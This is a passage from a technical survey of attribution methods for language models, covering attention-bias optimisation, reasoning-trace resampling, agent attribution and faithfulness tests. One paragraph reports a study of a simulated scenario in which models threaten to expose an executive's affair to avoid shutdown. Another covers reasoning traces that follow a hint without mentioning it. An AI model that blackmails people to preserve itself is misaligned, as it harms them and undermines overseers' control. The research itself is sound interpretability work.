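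Adding a bias of 2 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 2 to the last score changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

To get an attribution, Zhang and colleagues give each input token $i$ its own bias $\alpha_i$, which applies in every head and layer, and look for the biases that minimise

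$$-\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $p_\alpha(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the target with the biases applied. The function $\sigma$ maps each bias to a number between 0 and 1, so the second term penalises giving extra attention to many tokens. The fitted biases are the attribution scores. The researchers also tried separate biases for each head and layer, but the optimisation became unstable and the attributions didn't improve.

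To test how much text can be removed from long prompts, they deleted the lowest-scoring tokens and had Qwen3-14B answer questions from the rest. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 81.7% for the new method and 81.2% for AT2. With 5% of the tokens left, it was 51.2% for the new method and 36.2% for AT2. When the answer depended on one sentence hidden in irrelevant text, the new method also gave the relevant parts of the prompt a share of its total score roughly two to three times as large as AT2 did.

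The method's formula has no unique solution, because lowering all the biases by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the attention weights. The result may therefore depend on where the optimisation starts and when it stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of the optimisation. The method also takes far more computation than AT2, because it runs a separate optimisation for every answer.

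The scores also measure something slightly different from leave-one-out scores. They show which tokens would make the target more likely if the model attended to them more, and the model may not have used those tokens in the original run. In one of the paper's examples, 20% of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model overlooked "remaining", calculated 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% took hip-hop. After the researchers added a bias to "remaining", the model gave the correct answer of 60%. If we applied the method to the correct answer, "remaining" would probably score highly because the model had overlooked it.

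Zhang and colleagues corrected 45 of 50 such errors this way. They chose the problems and the tokens by hand, so a comparison with biases on randomly chosen tokens would help show how much the choice of token mattered.

### Reading attention and testing its effect

An attention map records how much weight each head gave to each token in one run. To find out whether those weights affected the output, we have to change them and measure the output again. Bastings and Filippova mention the objection that we can't change attention in a neural network while keeping everything else the same. In a transformer, new weights in one layer change the vectors, and often the attention, in all later layers, so the measured effect includes those changes too. That is fine if we want the total effect of attending to a token, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of one head's weight.

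A 2026 study by Dangal and Shakya shows that inferring an effect from attention weights can be misleading. They tested the idea that common words and punctuation help small models retain information from earlier text. They added a bias that raised attention to these tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. Predictions didn't improve significantly in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, and in OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances roughly cancelled losses at longer ones. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the results at longer distances are less certain.

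They conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through the amount of attention they receive. This is compatible with the password experiment, where more attention to "Vin" changed the answer because that position held a competing answer. More attention to a comma may do nothing if its vector contains little that the model still needs.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, separated attention from content more directly. They added typos to prompts, which made the tokenizer split familiar words into unusual pieces. Accuracy fell, and the pieces often received a disproportionate share of attention. When the researchers reduced attention to tokens with unusual vectors, accuracy got worse, by as much as 31 percentage points on mathematical word problems. Someone who looked only at the attention maps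 might have expected the opposite, concluding that the pieces were distracting the model and that redirecting its attention would help.

They then ran the model on the corrupted prompts and restored the attention pattern from the clean prompt, the original token embeddings, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each intervention recovered on 100 word problems. Negative numbers mean that accuracy fell further.

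| Model | Accuracy lost to typing errors | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 points | −41% | 56% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 points | −25% | 25% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 points | −164% | 21% | −50% |

The percentages are imprecise, especially for Qwen, where the loss was small to begin with. But restoring only the attention clearly did harm in three of the four models, and restoring both clearly helped in three. With the clean attention pattern, the model read from the right positions, but those positions still contained the wrong tokens. The extra attention to the misspelt pieces had apparently helped the model work out the intended words, which nobody could have learned from the weights alone.

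## Tracing long answers and reasoning back to the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains three sentences: "Ben buys three boxes of ten eggs. He breaks two. Four friends share the rest equally." When we ask how many eggs each friend gets, the model writes "30", then "28", then "7". At the last step it can divide 28 by 4. If we delete the sentence about the boxes but leave "30" and "28" in place, "7" stays about as likely as before, so the sentence gets a leave-one-out score near zero, even though the model couldn't have worked out the answer without it.

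Scores that hold the generated text fixed measure only a source's direct effect on the target, as with "dog" and "noir" in the translation example. They miss more of the source's influence as the reasoning gets longer, because the model copies more of what it needs into its own text.

### Multiplying influence along paths

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz propose a method called CAGE that passes the credit for generated text back to the prompt:

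1. For every generated token, use an existing attribution method to score all earlier tokens, including generated ones.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide each token's scores by their total so that they add up to one.
3. Treat the results as a graph, with a weighted arrow from each token to every later token it influenced.
4. Multiply the weights along each path from a source to the target, and add up the products for all paths.

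Suppose the raw scores for "7" are −2 for the boxes, 0 for the breakages, 4 for the friends, 1 for "30" and 5 for "28". After we set the −2 to zero, the total is 10. With invented scores for the other two tokens as well, the weights are:

| Generated token | Boxes | Breakages | Friends | "30" | "28" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| "28" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | – |
| "7" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

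The sentence about the boxes contributes to "7" by three paths. The path through "30" adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the path through "28" adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the path through "30" and then "28" adds 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.4. The text about the breakages scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the text about the friends keeps its direct score of 0.4. The direct scores alone would have been 0 for the boxes, 0 for the breakages and 0.4 for the friends.

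If $A$ is the square matrix of all the weights, with rows of zeros for the prompt, the totals for every token are

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Each successive power of $A$ adds paths one arrow longer, and the series ends because arrows only point forward in time. For a target of several tokens, CAGE adds up their rows. The paper also gives a shorter sum for a single token, but taken literally, it allows only one generated token between source and target, so it would give the boxes 0.2 instead of 0.4.

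### What the graph assumes

Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence that a source opposed the target. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice by arguing that negative weights make signs flip along a path, which cancels real influence.

CAGE normalises the scores for each generated token so that they sum to 1. Raw scores of 0.004 and 0.001 become 0.8 and 0.2, so CAGE can't show when the model hardly used the prompt and answered from what it learned in training.

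Multiplication assumes that "7" depends on the same aspect of "28" that the source influenced. For example, an instruction to write numbers as digits would make "28" more likely than "twenty-eight". CAGE would then give the instruction some credit for the answer through "28", although the division doesn't depend on how the model writes the number.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen3 (4B and 8B), using sentences as the units. The first dataset contained lists of nine Wikipedia claims, three of which the model had to repeat. The second contained arithmetic problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." The third was MorehopQA, which requires several steps of reasoning over a longer text. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly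 the probability of the original output fell.

CAGE did better than the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average, but the gains varied a lot. On MorehopQA with Qwen3 8B and leave-one-out as the underlying method, the area under the probability curve fell from 0.305 to 0.230, where lower is better. In one comparison on the Wikipedia claims, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. In a smaller test on MorehopQA, the area was 0.186 for the full method, 0.212 without normalisation, and 0.214 without normalisation and with negative scores allowed.

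The 40% average gain in faithfulness that the abstract reports comes from a different test on the arithmetic problems. That test counts how many of the necessary sentences got close to an equal share of the credit. It measures agreement with an answer key, and it would penalise a correct attribution map if the model had relied on one sentence more than the others.

### Rescoring the old answer or generating a new one

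The deletion test in that paper uses the probability of text the model had already written, so it can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route. As Nguyen points out, testing that requires a different experiment in which the model writes again.

Let $X$ be the prompt, $R$ the reasoning and $Y$ the answer. The probability of the answer, whatever the reasoning, is

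$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_R p(R \mid X)\, p(Y \mid X, R)$$

Deleting a source can change both factors, and the choice of experiment determines which changes we measure:

| After deleting a source | What the change measures |
|---|---|
| Rescore $Y$ with the original $R$ in place | The direct effect on the answer |
| Rescore $R$ and $Y$ together | The effect on the chance of this exact text |
| Generate new reasoning and a new answer | The total effect on the answer |

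The sentence about the boxes has a near-zero direct effect and a large total effect. An instruction to reason in French has the opposite pattern. Deleting it makes the original French text very unlikely, but the model will probably still answer 7.

Rescoring takes one run per ablation, but regenerating needs many samples because the sum runs over every chain of reasoning the model could write, and each sample gives only one answer. The samples are also long. The reasoning traces examined in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 4,200 tokens. At that length, generating 100 new answers each for the full prompt and ten ablations would take about 4.6 million tokens.

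Rescoring is the right experiment for questions about existing text, such as which passage led to an invented date in a summary. To find out whether an applicant would have been rejected without a certain line in the prompt, we should remove that line and regenerate the answer. Regenerating works best when the outcome is easy to check, such as a number or a yes-or-no decision.

### Removing a hint but keeping the reasoning

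A third experiment shows how much of a source's effect comes through the text the model has already generated. We keep the first part of the reasoning, delete the source, and let the model continue.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." Using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, they found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after every sentence, added the text before each cut to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

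The model chose the hinted answer more often as the borrowed beginning got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had evidently biased many small steps, and its effect persisted after the hint was removed. Some increase was inevitable, since every trace they chose ended in the hinted answer. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would have been a useful comparison. Another result avoids this problem because it covers all the traces. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

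They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name and email address. On average, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between résumés with Black women's names and those with white men's names. That figure comes from a regression rather than an intervention, and the result was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés.

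### Which sentence of the reasoning mattered

AT2 and similar methods can score a reasoning trace as part of the input, but they hold the rest of the trace fixed. Bogdan and colleagues instead resampled everything after a given point. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten math problems that a DeepSeek model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

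For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write another sentence $T$ instead. They discarded cases in which $T$ meant nearly the same as $S$, and compared the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

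The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model answers "19" in 90% of continuations with the sentence and 40% without it, and "20" in the rest. The sentence's importance is 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. This number is never negative, so a sentence that moved the model toward a wrong answer can score as highly as one that moved it toward the right answer.

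One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, overlooking that the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

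Across the traces, calculations had the highest importance under forced answers, whereas plans and changes of mind had the highest under resampling. This makes sense if the calculations mostly follow from the plan. The resampling estimate becomes noisy when nearly all the replacements mean the same as the original sentence, because few samples are left.

Resampling also underestimates a sentence's importance if the model restates the same idea soon after. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. They applied this method to a scenario in which a model at a simulated company threatens to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Across four models, removing sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and barely changed the outcome (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the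 model planned the threat mattered more. The result covers only the written reasoning, so it doesn't rule out a motive that the models never wrote down.

These scores link the answer only to the reasoning. We can then take the few sentences with the highest importance and attribute each one to the prompt with ContextCite or leave-one-out, holding the earlier text fixed. For the egg problem, we would explain "30" and "28" rather than "7". To test the whole chain, we can regenerate the answer without the top prompt sentence.

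### Agents that read tool results

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a mailbox, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its context therefore mixes the user's request with its own messages, stored memories and tool results.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, begin by revealing this history one step at a time. The score of step $i$ is the amount it adds to the log-probability of the action $a$:

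$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

They then score individual sentences inside the steps with the largest gains. In one case, an assistant that was supposed to urge extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence was the one about the laptop helping to earn $800.

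Each gain is a marginal contribution measured in only one order, the order of events, whereas a Shapley value averages marginal contributions over all possible orders. If two tool results contain the same account number, the earlier one therefore gets nearly all the credit.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, compared this method with leave-one-out on about 1,350 agent transcripts. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause of an action first:

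| Action | Position of the cause | Leave-one-out | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | Just before the action | 100% | 100% |
| | Further back | 12% | 47% |
| Unsafe action | Just before the action | 85% | 41% |
| | Further back | 37% | 30% |
| Refusal | Just before the action | 95% | 18% |
| | Further back | 45% | 13% |

The 100% figures mean little because those transcripts had only two candidates. The fall to 12% occurs because, after a few steps, an agent has usually repeated the user's request in its plans and tool calls, so deleting the original changes little, as with the boxes of eggs. The gain per step avoids this problem because it scores the request before the repetitions exist. Language models helped write the labels, so the table partly measures how plausible the attributions seem.

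A high score for a tool result doesn't mean that the action came from the tool. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a request in 24 matched cases. The user authorised the same action in both versions, but leave-one-out credit moved towards the tool result when the tool, rather than the user, supplied a needed value.

It also matters whether we delete a tool's result or the tool itself. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) criticizes studies that remove a tool for assuming that the rest of the agent's environment stays the same. In a database task, the tool may be the agent's only way to see the data, so removing it takes away information as well as an ability.

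To measure a step's total effect, we have to rerun the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples one decision, lets the agent continue many times and compares how often the run fails. Suppose an agent takes three steps, only the second matters, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. Starting from a failed run, resampling step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 50%. Resampling step 1 also lowers it to 50%, because the agent then takes step 2 again. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is step 2.

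If a failure required two mistakes, this rule would identify only the later one, so Shah also estimates Shapley values for the steps. In a simulation with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant step, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Shah checked accuracy only on such simulations, where the right answer was already known.

*TRACER* (2026) reduces the noise in a similar comparison by replaying both versions from the same saved point with the same three random seeds. This works less well once the two runs diverge and the agent is responding to different text. Replays also repeat the agent's actions. With real tools, an agent that had wrongly issued a refund might issue it again in dozens of replays, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

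## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

A language model reads "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.78. An attention map for this label highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", while a gradient map highlights "a" and "movie". Basu and Chakraborty (2026), who use this example in *ICE*, found that in every trial the gradient map's words preserved less of the prediction than randomly chosen words did.

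The map that looks right is also the more faithful one here, but Basu and Chakraborty found almost no relationship between the two qualities on a dataset in which people had marked the words that justify each answer. For each example, they measured how much a map overlapped with the marked words and how well it did on their test of faithfulness. The correlation was below 0.04 in magnitude for all three models, so overlap accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in faithfulness. They used only one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, but the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people mark what the model should have used. To find out what the model actually used, we have to change the input and run the model again.

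### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a prompt has four sentences. The model's answer has a probability of 0.9 with all four and 0.1 with none. Sentence A matters most, B matters less, C raises the probability only when A is missing, and D does nothing. One attribution method ranks them A, B, C, D, and another ranks them D, A, B, C.

A deletion test removes the sentences in ranked order and records the answer's probability after each removal. An insertion test starts with none of the sentences and restores them in the same order. With invented numbers, the curves are:

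| Sentences removed or restored | Deletion, A first | Deletion, D first | Insertion, A first | Insertion, D first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the rescaled curve | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

To compare prompts with different probabilities, we rescale each curve so that the full prompt counts as 1 and the empty one as 0. The first deletion curve becomes 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, and the area under it is 0.25. A good ranking has a small area under its deletion curve and a large area under its insertion curve, so the ranking that starts with A wins both tests.

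Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single point on these curves:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{top } k \text{ only})$$

For $k = 2$, the first ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0, and the second has 0.4 and 0.2. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be close to zero. If $f$ is a log-probability, comprehensiveness is the same as the top-k drop.

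It helps to run both the deletion and insertion tests because they respond differently to repeated text. If a rule appears twice in the prompt and a method ranks one copy first and the other last, deletion will barely lower the output's probability until the end, while insertion will raise it at the first step. A ranking that does well on insertion and badly on deletion may have ranked a duplicate too low.

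For methods with signed scores, it is better to remove supporting and opposing sources in separate tests. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) instead ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores, then replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. If the top-ranked token opposed the answer, removing it raises the answer's probability, but the adjusted curve stays flat, so finding that token does not improve the map's score.

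A test also has to address the same question as the attribution map. Nguyen's rule is that we should remove only the parts of the input that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the method explained.

### Broken text

Deletion tests have the same weakness as ablation methods, because the model has to respond to text with holes in it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this produces unnatural input. They counted a film-review sentence as unnatural if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. One version of the model, Gemma 2B, had extra training on classifying these reviews, and the other was the general instruction-tuned version. The ranges cover three attribution methods:

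| Treatment of the highest-scoring tokens | Unnatural for the classifier | Unnatural for the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0–2% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 1–2% | 97–100% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–1% | 93–99% |
| Hidden from attention | 0% | 63–81% |
| Rewritten by another model | 0–2% | 1–11% |

Both versions received the same kinds of damage, so the classifier's low figures don't mean that the text was normal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think training on a single task made the model less sensitive to how text normally looks. Most people who want attributions today use general models, so the last column matters more. If nearly every altered input is unusual for the model, a fall in probability may have little to do with the removed information.

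*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that removal tests are unsuitable for large language models, because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. That seems too strong, because if the answer stays the same without the prompt, the correct scores are all close to zero, and a map that gives a sentence a lot of credit is wrong. But the rescaled curves do become meaningless then, because they divide by the difference between the model's results on the full prompt and on the empty one. We should check that this difference is large before running the test.

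A test also favours attribution methods that use the same ablations as it does, as the comparison of ContextCite and AttriBoT showed for the top-k drop and LDS. Value Zeroing, for example, measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation, so it has an advantage on any test that zeroes tokens. This advantage is smaller when the test removes text in a different way.

### Scores that keep more words

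Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, tried to make the damage gentler by using scores as probabilities. Each token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and replaces its embedding with zeros otherwise. The comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. Both then measure how far the distribution over next tokens has moved, using the Hellinger distance:

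$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_w \big(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{p'_w}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance when all the embeddings are zero, the two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

One test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, the other removes it with that probability, and a higher result is better on both. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can therefore do well just by giving higher scores. Suppose only the first of four tokens matters. One method scores the tokens 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores all four 0.9. Both methods get the same results, because the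 first token is kept 90% of the time in one test and removed 90% of the time in the other. If the other tokens have even a small effect, the second method does better on both tests, although it doesn't distinguish between the tokens.

Huang and Chan's versions, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, make every method keep the same expected share of the tokens, $\pi$. They raise each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that

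$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For $\pi = 0.3$, the first method's scores already have the right average, so $\alpha$ is 1. The second method needs an $\alpha$ of about 11.4, which turns every 0.9 into 0.3. It now keeps the important token only 30% of the time, while the first method still keeps it 90% of the time. Repeating the test for many values of $\pi$ gives a curve for each method, and Huang and Chan compare the areas under the curves.

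They also run the tests with attention frozen as it was for the original prompt. This separates the effect of losing a token's content from the effect of the model shifting its attention to other tokens when that token is removed.

In tests with Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, did well on π-Soft-NC, while no method was consistently best on π-Soft-NS. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but a row of zeroed embeddings is still unlike any text. Because scores must be between 0 and 1, the test can't check whether a method correctly identified opposing tokens.

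### Edits that keep the text natural

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead let a second language model rewrite the highlighted words. They trained this editor on sentences with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, together with the correct label, so that it learned to fill the gaps with text that fits a given label. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model being explained for a label, such as "positive", and use its second choice, such as "negative", as the foil.
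2. Score the tokens by how much they favour the label over the foil.
3. Mask the top 10% and have the editor fill the gaps to suit the foil.
4. If the model doesn't change its label, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method is more faithful on this test if the editor needs to change fewer tokens. The table shows the average percentage masked, with the smallest of the three editors:

| Attribution method | Classifier, film reviews | General model, film reviews | General model, news topics |
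|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

The simplest methods did best on the film reviews, and KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were hardly better than chance. Integrated Gradients used only five steps, which may have worsened its results. On the news topics, no method beat random scores for the general model with this editor.

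For the general model, the ranking of methods stayed much the same across editors, but the other ways of removing tokens gave rankings that agreed poorly with each other. This is good evidence that broken text distorted the usual tests.

The test doesn't quite measure contribution, though. Changing "is" to "isn't" can reverse a review's meaning, so a map that highlights "is" could score well even if that word didn't contribute to the original label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may learn shortcuts that flip the label. They tried the method only on classification, where the foil is obvious and the texts are fairly short.

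### Comparing with random choices

Basu and Chakraborty keep the usual ablations but ask whether a map does better than chance under the same damage. They take the 20% of tokens with the highest scores as the map's selection, $r$, and calculate how much of the prediction survives when only those tokens remain:

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

In a film example, the probability of "positive" is 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty input and 0.72 for "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty input, a retention of 0.79. The next step is to draw 50 random pairs of words and count how many the attribution map beats. If it beats 46, the win rate is 92%.

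A win rate of 92% is inconclusive for a single sentence. Basu and Chakraborty calculate the p-value by adding 1 to the number of random sets that did at least as well, then dividing by 51. A 92% win rate means four such sets, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. Averaging over many examples gives stronger evidence, and they used 500 per dataset.

Random sets suffer from broken text too, so the comparison removes part of that problem. To see how much remains, they ran each test in two ways. One deletes the tokens outside the selection, and the other replaces them with text from other examples. These are some of the win rates for attention maps:

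| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77% | 78% |

In the first row, the same maps look very faithful with one kind of removal and slightly worse than chance with the other. The choice of removal can also determine which method seems better. On that task, gradient maps had a win rate of 84% under deletion, just behind attention, and 83% under replacement, far ahead of it. Replacement isn't necessarily fairer, because text from other examples can introduce competing evidence. When both tests agree, as they do for Qwen, we can be more confident in the result.

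Basu and Chakraborty describe nearly a third of the English deletion results as "anti-faithful" because the win rate was below 50%. That threshold is too high, since a method with no information would fall below 50% about half the time. Of these 18 results, 16 were between 40% and 50%. The other two, both for gradient maps, were 39% and 29.5%, and only these maps seem to point consistently to the wrong words.

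### A needle in a haystack

We could avoid most of these problems if we knew which parts of a prompt the model had to use. One way is to plant a shortcut in the training data, so that the model learns to rely on a known word. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Attention Bias Optimization, put the answer in a known place instead. They hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and end the prompt by asking for the password. The names are invented, so the model can't know the answer from training. After checking that the model answers correctly, they compute attributions for "Yin" and measure the hit ratio:

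$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the system prompt, hidden sentence and question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

The table gives their hit ratios for Mistral 7B. From these we can also calculate how the average score of a relevant token compares with that of an irrelevant one:

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant to irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant to irrelevant, 10,000 tokens |
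|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25 |

With 10,000 tokens, every established method gave more than 90% of its total score to text unrelated to the password. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods can be actively misleading for long prompts.

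The last two columns suggest a milder conclusion, that AT2's hit ratio fell from 20.4% to 5.6% mainly because the longer prompt had ten times as many tokens to add up. On average, its relevant tokens stood out more from the rest as the prompt grew. About 72 tokens are relevant, whatever the length of the prompt. If each of them scored 10 and each of the other 9,928 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt scored 1, the ranking would be perfect, but the hit ratio would be only 720/10,648, or 6.8%.

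Averages can hide individual mistakes, and some distractor tokens scored highly. In AT2's heat map, many of these were punctuation marks and common words. But the rankings were useful when Zhang and colleagues used them to shorten long documents. With 10% of the tokens left, Qwen3-14B answered 56% of questions correctly when the tokens were selected using AT2's ranking, compared with 3.6% when they were selected using random scores.

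A low hit ratio does matter if we add up token scores to compare passages. In the imagined example, a 20-token sentence with the password would score 200 and an irrelevant chapter of 1,000 tokens would score 1,000, so the chapter would rank first. The small scores do no harm if we only want the ten highest-scoring tokens.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the test together with their own method, which is well suited to it because the method's penalty on extra attention should help keep the scores of unimportant tokens low. Subtracting 1 from every score in the imagined example would likewise raise its hit ratio from 6.8% to 100% without changing the ranking. It would be fairer to count how many of the 72 highest-scoring tokens are relevant. The test also covers only copying an answer from one place, so it doesn't show how the methods handle reasoning over several passages.

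Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, built a more controlled test with a known answer. They trained small networks to recognise strings from artificial grammars until the networks made no mistakes, which a network can do only by using the grammar's rules. They then tested whether methods for detecting feature interactions could recover those rules. Some could, but success on the artificial languages didn't reliably predict performance on English. Success on the password test may likewise not predict how well a method works on other inputs.

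### Maps that survive random weights

A method can also fail by producing nearly the same map whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but could only guess on new ones, so their maps, if faithful, should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

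Plain gradients passed both checks. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed when the weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several layers had been randomized, a bird was still visible in their maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape remains visible even if the gradients are noise. Something similar could happen with text, because tokens whose embedding vectors have large norms may get large scores from any model.

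*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these checks depend on the task. It combined several objects in one image and trained the model to label only one of them, and guided backpropagation passed that version. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a later finding that some similarity measures stay high because the structure of the input survives the randomisation, so a high similarity may be partly caused by the measure. The check can still find serious problems in new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to three variants of its own method for image models, and one variant's attributions before and after the last three layers were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00.

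For a language model, we can randomise the last few layers and recompute the attribution map for the same target token. If the ranking of input tokens hardly changes, we shouldn't use the method to debug the model. We learn much less if the ranking does change, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass this test.

### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate study, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method,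 or didn't know what to do.

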